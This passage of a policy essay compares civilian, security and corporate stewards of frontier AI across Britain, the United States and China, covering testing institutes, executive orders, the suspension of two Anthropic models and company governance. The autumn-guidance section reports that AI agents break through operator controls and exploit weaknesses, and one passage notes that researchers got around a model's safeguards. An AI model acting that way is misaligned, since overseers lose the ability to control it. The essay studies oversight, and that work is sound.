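This mixture lets UK AISI use what GCHQ knows about state hackers while hiring academics and publishing research. It kept publishing research under Beaumont, including an evaluation of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack.

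The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that UK AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory showed that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI for defence and national security. It said this carried its own risks.

Outsiders can't see what UK AISI tells GCHQ, including about flaws that GCHQ might prefer to exploit. UK AISI's published work suggests that its staff prefer disclosure, but a new director might not. A legal duty to report serious flaws to the developer would be as useful for UK AISI as for a security agency.

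### Finding staff and keeping them independent

AI companies can pay several times what a government can, so civilian bodies have trouble hiring the people they need. UK AISI has recruited better than many expected. Its senior staff have included former leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it offers researchers early access to models from several companies, which no single company can offer.

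Governments can easily squander this advantage. On his first day in office in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. The move brought UK AISI closer to the prime minister, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

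Hiring from industry worsens another problem, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because staff may share the views of their former colleagues, hope to work for the companies later, or go easy on a developer to keep access to its models. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

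Company funding creates a similar risk. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million of the £27 million in UK AISI's alignment fund, about a fifth, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A new British biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. UK AISI will still publish bad news about both companies, as its report on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But a laboratory that got most of its resources from them could be slower to criticise them.

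A regulator with legal powers can still be captured by the industry it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses aircraft, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. It had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, partly because it had too few engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after China and the European Union had done so.

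A shortage of experts can lead to capture, because an agency that cannot check a company's work has to trust the company. The 737 MAX suggests a partial remedy, since several regulators had the power to ground the aircraft and a weak decision by one did not bind the others. Countries that test AI models separately would have some of the same protection if developers gave all of them access.

### Can a civilian body act fast enough?

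The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. If AI research accelerates sharply, a law could be obsolete before anyone can enforce it.

Writing a law takes much longer than using one, however. Pfizer asked the FDA for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. The FDA could move quickly because it had published its standards in advance, so its staff knew what to look for when the results arrived. In June it had told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and in October it had asked for about two months of safety data after vaccination.

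An AI regulator could do the same by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release, who could issue the order and how soon a court would review it. It would still be at a disadvantage in an attack that unfolded over hours, the kind of event security agencies have the most practice handling. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that Britain's October budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

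### Who can fire the head of an agency?

Advocates of civilian bodies often want them to be independent, so that a leader can't dismiss an official for delaying a favoured company's model. In the United States, Congress used to protect the heads of certain agencies by allowing the President to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty, as it did for members of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

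The US President can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He said that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress could not restrict his power to remove her. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

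Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who answers to the voters for how officials use it. He argued that voters cannot fairly hold a President responsible for officials the President cannot remove. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution's text, history and past practice all allow Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal, as Ballotpedia reports.

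The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the heads of bodies that exercise no executive power from dismissal, or exactly where executive power begins. It also treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible exception. On the same day, it ruled in *Trump v. Cook* that the administration had dismissed a Federal Reserve governor without letting her argue her case. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) describes that ruling as narrow.

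An AI commission that made rules, issued fines or granted licences would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss its leaders. The leaders of a body that only tested models and reported to Congress might still qualify for protection from dismissal, but that body would have none of those powers.

Slaughter weakens the case for civilian bodies in the United States, because a President can now dismiss the head of an AI regulator as easily as the director of the CIA. But Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set an agency's duties in law and let people challenge its decisions in court. It could also require the agency to publish test results by a fixed date, so that the public would see them even if the President fired its director.

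UK AISI is no better protected. Parliament has not established it in law, and the prime minister moved it to another department by announcement. The EU AI Office is harder for one leader to control because no single government can dismiss the Commission, but its staff still work for politicians who have to consider trade and foreign relations as well as safety.

### Whom does the public trust?

Supporters also claim that civilian bodies are more legitimate. Surveys of public trust can test only part of this claim, because trusting an institution is different from accepting that it has the right to decide.

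The main historical baseline is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the best interests of the public. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% had as much in the US military. Civilian government ranked lower, so the survey supported a role for scientists but not a preference for civilian officials over the military.

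More recent surveys show limited trust in both government and companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Later that year, Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reported how far about 32,000 adults in 25 countries trusted several governments and the EU to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Only 44% of Americans trusted their own government. These answers may partly reflect general feelings about each power, since few respondents probably knew much about its AI rules.

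People seem to prefer that experts from outside government and companies test AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. That favours the testing institute, provided people regard its staff as independent.

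None of these recent questions compared civilian bodies directly with the military, but general measures of trust suggest that the military would do well in such a comparison in the United States. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 62% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 30% for the presidency and 10% for Congress. The question did not mention AI, and people who trust the army to defend the country may not want it to decide which chatbots they can use. Even so, a new civilian agency could not assume that the public would support it in a dispute with the Pentagon.

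Support for giving public bodies real power is stronger. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom for a 2025 report. Of those surveyed, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. UK AISI does not have that power.

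## Who oversees frontier AI in Washington and Beijing now?

No American agency has a clear legal power to stop a dangerous AI product either. During 2026 officials in Washington argued over which part of the government should test frontier models and who should see the results. Some wanted to strengthen CAISI, the civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department, while others wanted security officials to have more say. By mid-November President Trump had put his Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy, and CAISI had no permanent head.

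### CAISI before the June order

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later renamed it. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them before release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, under agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes as covering national security risks, mainly from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI has also tested Chinese models and published its findings, including security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

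In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it, according to Fortune (2026).

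That same month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI. The White House forced him out after four days, which some officials blamed on the feud with Anthropic. A government might reasonably hesitate to appoint someone who would have to test his former employer, but the White House could have checked for that conflict before he started.

In May CAISI announced that it would also test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House told it to take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order on AI security.

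### Executive Order 14409

Trump declined to sign the first version of the order in May because he feared it would slow innovation. He signed a revised one on 2 June. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to powerful models, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows 30. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the revision also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the number of days was the only substantive change.

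The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three departments in charge of testing: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its civilian cyber-defence agency). It gave them 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

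They also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under a separate part of the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

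The NSA director has the most important power, which is to make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The order does not mention CAISI, and it covers only hacking, whereas CAISI's agreements include biological and chemical risks. Under its last provision on testing, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

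Supporters had good reasons for bringing in the NSA. The House Republican Policy Committee, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the government needs an "early look" at powerful models to learn their risks. The NSA knows more than CAISI about how states attack computers. There is also a case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published one could show enemies which attacks the government can detect, or help a developer train a model to score just under the threshold.

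Critics object more to the lack of any check on the testing than to the testing itself. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and no review by Congress's auditors. Smaller companies and outside researchers will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for them.

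The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it. To remedy this, it proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres hold security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they rely on Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they might be slow to tell the NSA it was wrong.

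### CAISI goes quiet

About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, as one of those officials. Cairncross and Bessent had both pushed to give security more weight in testing.

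The story relies on unnamed sources, who disagreed about motives. Some took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman denied any split and said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

OpenAI defended CAISI and asked that it get more money and responsibilities. Its praise for CAISI's technical skill may well be deserved, but OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because CAISI cannot delay a model release and security officials might try to.

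Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a strong role for the NSA and praised its expertise, but asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had shown how Chinese models compare with American ones and warned businesses away from unsafe models. This argument should appeal to security officials, because companies can act on warnings about Chinese models only if they can read them.

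The day before, the House Science Committee had approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The halt did not cover everything. In July NIST launched a new platform for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But in November, long after the order's 60 days had run out, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had not resumed publishing its research.

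### How the government suspended two models

The June order had disclaimed compulsory licensing. Ten days after signing it, the administration imposed a licence requirement by another route.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about the models' safeguards to Bessent. Within about a day, on 12 June, Lutnick sent Amodei the letter that began the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government did not officially publish it, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

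CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department signed the letter, but the main argument was among people with access to the President, including Bessent, Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

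The order's legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a foreigner who queries a model on an American server receives only its answer, not the model. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the department had no authority for the order. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies, so a customer has to make the difficult argument that the department lacked the power altogether. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, and the courts may never settle the question.

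Rasser argues that even a sound technical case for the order needed a fair procedure, and that without one the government had taken one company's word over another's. His argument doesn't rely on the theory, held by some, that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He wants Congress to create an agency with its own emergency powers, so that officials have a milder option than a worldwide shutdown.

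### The NSA asks for "all" models

By late August the NSA had a leading role in the new testing programme. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The request is wider than the order, which gives the government early access only to models above the threshold. The NSA has a practical reason for the wider request, because nobody can tell whether a model is above the threshold without testing it. Under the order a developer can still refuse, but that may be unwise after the government took two models off the market in June. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that officials might use early access to extract concessions, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

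### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name*, 2026), so it does not refer to AI that far outperforms the best people. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order also gives the President's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. That definition could change which products existing AI laws cover.

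Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a few days after six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Michael from the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

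The White House has not released the Force's charter, but the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico obtained a copy. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, in Hindustan Times, lists the subjects the Force covers, including biosecurity, the water supply, banking, energy, transport and farming. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Vice-President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

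The charter gives the Force 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on standards for advanced models, the dangers of too much regulation, and AI's risks, including threats to civil liberties. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The published accounts describe no requirement for Trump to release it.

Clayton is an unusual intelligence chief, so putting the Director of National Intelligence in charge may be less of a win for the security side than it looks. Combs (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* that he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the civilian regulator of financial markets. Clayton has said he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Trump also wants the Force to consult consumers,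 religious organisations and public interest groups, which intelligence agencies rarely do.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael presents model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that a task force is no substitute for a strategy that Congress has authorised. Some Republicans may have doubts too. The UA.News article *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites a Politico report that nobody told several influential Republican senators about the plan beforehand.

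### Autumn: joint guidance and a prosecutors' task force

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, describes them as the first government guidance of its kind. The guidance covers incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. It excludes cases in which a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the hacker has instructed the agent. Under the practices, companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, keep a quick way to shut agents down, and start or resume training only when their leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

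The NSA unit that helped write the guidance, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, put its name to it publicly, and any company can use it. So a security agency will publish when publishing helps defenders. But general advice is much easier to publish than a finding that a particular American company's model is dangerous, and officials had stopped CAISI's assessments of particular models.

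The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate AI cases across the department, recommend which ones to pursue and act as the main contact with Clayton's Force. The National Law Review notes that prosecutors may have to tell the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. The memo does not seem to give the task force a veto, but the extra notice can slow a case and gives a company's lawyers another set of officials to lobby.

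Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force is meant to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also absorbs a task force that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. It could therefore help to weaken other potential stewards of AI, such as state governments, as well as punish criminals.

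CAISI lost another leader when Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs it as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or bury its findings. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more influence and money, which is possible, since its technical work had so little effect in June.

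### Who can do what

Most of the powers below rest on executive orders, contracts and older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Body | Test a model | Publish results | Delay or stop a model | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Officials halted its model assessments in June | No | Voluntary agreements; no statute of its own |
| NSA | Yes, for hacking ability, if the developer agrees | The benchmark is classified; officials may share results with developers | No; developers may offer up to 30 days of early access | Executive Order 14409 |
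| Commerce Department | Through CAISI | Can publish its orders, but kept the June letter private | Yes in practice, by requiring a licence for foreign users | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; its use on hosted models is disputed |
| Pentagon | As a customer | As it chooses | Can stop buying and press its contractors to do the same | Procurement and supply-chain law |
| Justice Department | No | Usually files charges in open court | Only with a court's help | Federal criminal and civil law |
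| FTC | Can demand documents | Publishes its complaints and orders | Can act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission Act |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known power | Reports to the President and his chief of staff | No known power | Presidential charter |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owns the model |

Only the developer has every power in the table. The one public body that took a model off the market used an export law, which is an odd tool for judging whether a model is safe for Americans to use. CAISI has no statute like the one that gave the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 ownership of the bombs, and even that commission lost much of its control within a few years.

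### Did the security agencies win?

The events of 2026 fit part of the case against security-led oversight. Once security officials gained influence, public reporting on models stopped, the new tests became classified, and the government focused more narrowly on hacking. The Super Intelligence Force's charter broadens that focus again, but so far only by listing subjects for a report.

But most of the new power went to the White House. White House officials silenced CAISI, and the Commerce Department, a civilian body, suspended Fable 5 after a struggle among the President's advisers. The NSA did neither. Civilian status did not protect CAISI's independence or make the Commerce Department open. If Trump had put CAISI in charge of the new tests, the same people could have told it what to publish and replaced its head when they liked. All four leaders of the Force also depend on the President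 for their jobs, including the chairman of the FTC since the Supreme Court's ruling in June.

Officials reversed the suspension in 18 days because customers noticed at once and complained, but they had not reversed the publishing halt five months later. Few people outside the field would notice a missing report, and nobody can say what it would have contained. That is a reason to worry more about quiet changes to oversight than about dramatic ones.

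It is hard to learn much more than this from a single administration. Fear of a powerful new model, the quarrel with Anthropic, rivalry between advisers, company lobbying and a dislike of regulation all influenced the same decisions, and the sources for many of those decisions are anonymous. Outsiders also cannot compare the quality of the testing, because the NSA's results are secret and CAISI's now are too. A fairer trial would have both agencies test the same models and let independent experts with clearances see which caught more problems, but nobody has announced one.

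### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. On early counts, they would hold at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, with two Senate and 25 House races undecided, according to Novak in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The new members take office in January.

Investigating is the easiest step for the new majorities, and both Novak and Engadget expect them to look into AI companies. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and call witnesses without the President's consent. They could ask for the Commerce Department's letter and the evidence behind it, the instruction to CAISI, and the Force's charter. The administration might resist, and a fight over documents can last for years. The intelligence committees could ask to see the classified benchmark. Federal law already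 requires the agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities, though lawyers could argue about whether testing a company's product counts as one.

Passing a law is harder. If Democrats won every undecided race, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need Republican votes to pass any law Trump opposed, so Republican senators like Budd would matter even with a majority that large.

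Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, might attract those votes because it is modest. It would put CAISI into law, authorise $20 million for it and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments. The bill would not require any developer to submit a model. Its supporters have only a few weeks to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, after which they would have to reintroduce it. A broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. The largest developers would have to hire these auditors but would not have to do what they say.

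Congress could also attach a condition to CAISI's funding, such as publishing a summary of each model assessment within a fixed time. Spending bills have to pass in some form every year, so a President finds them harder to veto than a separate AI law. The Force's report should arrive about a month into the session. If members can get a copy, those who dislike its advice will be able to hold hearings on it.

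### China's overseers

In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy, and ministries and agencies carry it out. The most important regulator of AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same staff work for the state and the party.

| Body | Type | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|
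| Cyberspace Administration of China | Party office and state regulator | Writes rules, registers and checks public AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State ministry | Industrial policy and standards; an academy under it tests models |
| National Development and Reform Commission | State planning body | Investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State ministry that also serves a party commission | Research programmes and ethics rules |
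| Ministry of Public Security | Police | Enforces cybersecurity law and co-signs AI rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence service | Spying, counterespionage and protection of secrets |
| Central Military Commission | Party and state command of the armed forces | Military AI |

In 2023 the CAC and six other bodies issued rules for generative AI. Before offering the public a chatbot that can influence opinion, a company must assess its security and register it. Regulators can order a service that breaks the rules to suspend operations. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. China therefore has a routine system of permission before release, which the United States lacks.

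The system mainly tests for forbidden speech. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must keep at least 2,000 test questions, put a sample of at least 1,000 to its model and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Officials also question the models themselves. The requirements' list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, then covers discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights.

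A chatbot could pass all this and still be very good at hacking. Chinese institutions have begun to study such dangers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of models' hacking and biological abilities in 2025, and a government-backed framework that September discussed the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025, China presented its counterpart to UK AISI, a network of universities and institutes that mainly represents the country in international discussions. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a company could use a powerful model for its own AI research without registering it.

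Chinese officials also direct companies by less formal means. A state-backed fund holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and can appoint a director. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. An American official would probably need an export rule, a contract or a court order to get the same results.

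The distinction between civilian and security bodies does matter in China. Ministries that want growth argue with officials who want control, and sometimes win. The CAC's first draft of the 2023 rules required AI output to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for research.

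In China, the separation between civilian bodies and the intelligence services is weakest where secrets are involved. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since 2021 companies have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, that the ministry's system shares these reports with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security. If an AI model found a serious flaw in a Chinese company's software, the company's report could reach the country's spies before anyone had fixed the flaw.

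The clearinghouse in Trump's June order carries a milder form of the same risk, because the NSA will hear about flaws that it might prefer to exploit. But American companies can decline to take part, and a customer was able to sue the Commerce Department eleven days after it restricted Anthropic's models. Chinese law also lets companies challenge some official decisions, but the courts and the regulator both answer to the Communist Party.

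## Can the companies that build AI be trusted to steward it?

In the United States, the companies that build frontier models already make most of the decisions about them. Supporters of this arrangement think governments would do worse. Critics reply that the companies are judging their own products, with trillions of dollars at stake.

### The case for the companies

Companies built all the leading AI models. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier project. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen says private firms built the strongest models even in China, where the state plays a much larger part in the economy.

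AI companies also have far more money than public bodies do. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 900 times UK AISI's yearly budget.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against replacing the companies with the state. He says that every revolution in communications technology leads to calls for political control. He rejects both government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He argues that markets show what works because many firms can try different things and fail, whereas a government that part-owned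 AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He also fears for free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is strongest for products, because competition is a good way to find out which coding assistant programmers prefer. Competition works less well for deciding whether a developer should delay a dangerous training run, since most of the harm from a bad run would fall on people who aren't the company's customers, and customers may reward the company that goes first.

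Supporters also say that several companies can check one another. Amazon's researchers, for instance, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the government to suspend it. But some of these companies own shares in others. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offer price, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares in a private sale alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. To its credit, Amazon reported the flaw despite its stake, but a company that owns part of a rival has a reason to keep quiet about the rival's mistakes.

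### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This structure lets directors give up profit but hardly forces them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a board for neglecting this duty. Both companies have therefore given a separate body power over the board.

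| | OpenAI | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who can remove directors | The foundation | The trust can remove its four, but one of them only with a board committee's consent |
| Who chooses the overseers | The foundation's directors choose new directors | The trustees choose new trustees |
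| What outside investors control | They appoint no directors | Less than half of the votes on general matters |
| Who can constrain the overseers | State attorneys general can enforce the terms they agreed | Founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust |

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of the company. The foundation's safety committee can block the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the restructuring on conditions including that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

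The OpenAI Foundation had little independence from the company it oversees. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, though Delaware required it to have at least two directors outside that board within a year. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so a safety decision that costs the company money would also leave the foundation with less for charity.

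Formal control has failed once at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had full power to do. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and the staff, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but they could have left OpenAI with almost no staff.

OpenAI may soon have to answer to public investors too. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, but said the listing might be "a while" off because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. It has since added the heads of two banks to its board, which the foundation still oversees, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of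 Potential IPO*.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced that the trust recently appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It can, however, choose directors who would.

The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it sounds because the trust freely chooses only three directors. It nominates a fourth, but can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)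 reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and that it has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee.

Vacancies can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

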